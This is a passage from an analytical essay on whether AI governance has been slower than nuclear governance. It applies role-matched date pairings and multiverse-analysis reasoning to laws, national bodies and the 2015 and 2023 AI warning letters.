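The tests rule out some pairings, but several remain. Statisticians handle this situation with multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible version of an analysis and report all the results. In *Making Uncertainty Visible*, Linde, Sun and colleagues (2026) applied it to a study of whether news outlets cover China more when their countries trade more with it. They identified six decisions that the original researchers could reasonably have made differently, such as which words counted as a mention of China, and obtained 144 combinations. The central estimate was positive in all of them, but in some the uncertainty range included no effect.

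The twelve pairings are a small multiverse, but a larger one is not always better. Linde and colleagues discuss an analysis with 3.6 billion combinations, in which, according to a critic, bad models obscured the valid ones. They recommend a limited set of choices, with reasons for each inclusion and omission. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) similarly advises researchers to include only analyses based on a causal account that somebody will defend. It applied this rule to three well-known cases. One finding that had looked fragile still did, but another no longer looked fragile.

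According to *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026), all versions of an analysis must also measure the same quantity or comparable ones. Otherwise the results may differ because the question has changed. This is another reason to pair dates that have the same role. The time from a scientific proof to a law and the time from a public alarm to a law measure different things, so a ratio between them is hard to interpret.

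Near-duplicate pairings cause the opposite problem. Linde and colleagues imagine a researcher who repeats an analysis a million times, each time leaving out one unimportant observation. The results would all agree, but their agreement would mean nothing. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out 104 days apart, so two pairings that differ only in which of these dates they use should count as little more than one.

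### Feasibility and public awareness

The Chicago reactor and the two earlier AI events each proved that something worked. Hiroshima and the two later AI events brought the technology to public attention, although ChatGPT did this much more than GPT-4. Pairing only events that played the same role leaves four pairings. The table repeats their ratios, counting the EU AI Act as the first AI law.

| Role-matched pairing | First law | First national body |
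|---|---|---|
| Reactor and AlexNet | 3.22 | 3.02 |
| Reactor and GPT-3 | 1.14 | 0.94 |
| Hiroshima and ChatGPT | 1.69 | 0.94 |
| Hiroshima and GPT-4 | 1.41 | 0.65 |

In all four pairings, AI governance took longer than nuclear governance to produce a first law and a first UN body. The UN body took 1.67 to 5.85 times as long. AI was faster to a first national body in three pairings, but two of those were close to ties.

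The finding about laws depends on which AI law counts as the first. If China's generative-AI measures count, AI was faster in every pairing except the one with AlexNet. If only American laws count, AI is already certain to be slower in all four pairings.

These pairings have weaknesses under the other tests. The reactor fails the knowledge test because Congress did not know it existed. Leaving out the secret years would shorten the nuclear interval and make AI look even slower, but it would also move the nuclear start date from the reactor to Hiroshima, and the paired events would no longer play the same role.

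AlexNet passes the recognition test only within its own field. GPT-3 does better on that test, so 1.14 is the more useful of the two feasibility ratios for a first law. But this ratio is sensitive to the start date. If the proof of feasibility were dated after 2 December 2020, about six months after the GPT-3 paper, AI governance would be faster than nuclear governance.

The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 fail the order test for the EU AI Act as a whole, because work on the Act was already under way, but pass it for the chapter on general-purpose models. This head start can only have helped the EU finish sooner, yet AI governance was still slower than nuclear governance. The result would reverse only if the public became aware of AI after 7 August 2023, more than eight months after ChatGPT's release.

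Pairing Hiroshima with ChatGPT is the best of the four options, because the public and most politicians learned of each event at the same time and saw its importance within days or weeks. But measured from these dates, nuclear and AI governance took nearly the same time to produce a first national body.

### An AI counterpart to Einstein's letter

Warnings are the hardest type of event to pair, because AI has had many. Three open letters are the obvious candidates, but they differ in what they asked for, whom they addressed and what happened next.

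The earliest is *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. It called for research on how to gain AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". The count should start on 11 January 2015, when Galef (2015) announced the letter on the institute's site in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, although the institute's page for the letter gives a date of 28 October. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, says more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. They included all three founders of DeepMind. The total later passed 11,000.

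The 2015 letter was a mild public appeal to the signatories' own profession rather than to a government, and the response came from a private donor. Four days after the launch, Elon Musk promised $10 million for research grants, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported. In 1939, Einstein also asked for research and suggested private donors, but he was writing to a president about a weapon that an enemy might build.

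The same institute published the second letter, dated 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. They warned of propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation. More than 30,000 people signed, but the leading laboratories did not agree to the pause. Britain set up its AI task force the following month, though the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 could explain that equally well.

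On 30 May 2023 hundreds of experts and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. This was the gravest of the three warnings, but the signatories didn't address it to anyone or ask for a particular measure. It also fails the order test for Britain's institute, because the task force behind the institute already existed.

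The table shows the time from each letter to the EU AI Act and to the founding of Britain's institute. The ratios compare these intervals with the 2,556 days (7.0 years) from Einstein's letter to the Atomic Energy Act, which also created the first national nuclear body.

| AI warning | Days to EU AI Act | Ratio | Days to UK institute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 letter | 3,490 | 1.37 | 3,217 | 1.26 |
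| March 2023 pause letter | 498 | 0.19 | 225 | 0.09 |
| May 2023 extinction statement | 429 | 0.17 | 156 | 0.06 |

The EU AI Act came 9.6 years after the 2015 letter but 1.4 years after the pause letter, so the choice of letter decides the result. AI governance looks slower than nuclear governance if the warning came before 2 August 2017, and faster if it came later.

The 2015 letter is the better match for Einstein's 1939 letter because it came at a similar point in the sequence. Einstein wrote before anyone had proved that a chain reaction would work and six years before the public knew of the bomb. The 2015 letter came before GPT-3 and almost eight years before ChatGPT. By 2023 the public was already using the technology, so that year's warnings are more like the atomic scientists' campaign after Hiroshima. Pairing them with Einstein's letter fails the role test and reintroduces the immortal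 time.

Even so, 1939 and 2015 are a poor match. Roosevelt heard the warning in person, whereas news coverage of the 2015 letter does not show that any head of government read it. So a ratio of 1.37 is weak evidence that AI governance was slower.

### Objections to role matching

The roles match only loosely. The bombing of Hiroshima killed tens of thousands of people and the release of ChatGPT killed none, so calling both "public awareness" hides the strongest reason governments had to act in 1945. People who had seen a city destroyed ought to have acted faster than people who had tried a chatbot. That difference matters when judging the result, but not when choosing which dates to pair, because the role test can establish only that the two intervals start from comparable points in each history, not that the dangers were equal.

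The comparison also rests on only two histories. Hatz notes that scholars who draw lessons from the nuclear case acknowledge this limit. Zaidi and Dafoe point to the problem of having a single case, and Ord to the lack of any record of what would otherwise have happened. Comparing two intervals can show which was shorter, but not how long governing a new technology normally takes, so a finding that AI governance was slower than nuclear governance would not mean that it was slow by general standards.

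More cases would help establish how long a law normally takes to follow an event. DeLeo and colleagues recount that the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which President Bush signed 512 days after the ship ran aground. They also credit the attacks of 11 September 2001 with major changes to aviation security. The president signed a law on that subject 69 days after the attacks. Compared with these cases, both the 360 days from Hiroshima to the Atomic Energy Act and the 610 from ChatGPT to the EU AI Act look fairly ordinary. But people remember these laws because they passed, and a proper norm would also have to include events that led to no law. DeLeo and colleagues observe, for example, that school shootings in the United States attract great attention but do not often change policy.

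The third objection is that a rule chosen after the results are known can be biased, because anyone who proposes role matching now can already see which pairings favour which side. Linde and colleagues raise the same problem about multiverse analysis, where researchers can bias the result by choosing which versions of the analysis to include. They recommend registering the choices in advance and having independent experts check them.

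Nobody can preregister a choice about 1946, but the result can be tested under a different rule. If only the knowledge test is applied, without role matching, the letter and the reactor are excluded and Hiroshima is paired with each of the four AI start events. AI is still slower to the EU's law in all four pairings, and the result for the first national body is still mixed, with AI faster in two and slower in two. The main finding about laws therefore does not depend on the role test alone, but it does depend on leaving out the 2023 warnings.

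Researchers can still register pairings in advance for institutions that do not exist yet. They could commit now to applying the four role-matched pairings for feasibility and public awareness to the first international AI inspectorate. To match the IAEA's speed, governments would have to found the inspectorate by June 2027 if the reactor is paired with AlexNet. The other three pairings give dates between November 2034 and March 2035. These dates are close together because the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT (916 days) happens to be similar to the gap between the reactor and Hiroshima (978 days).
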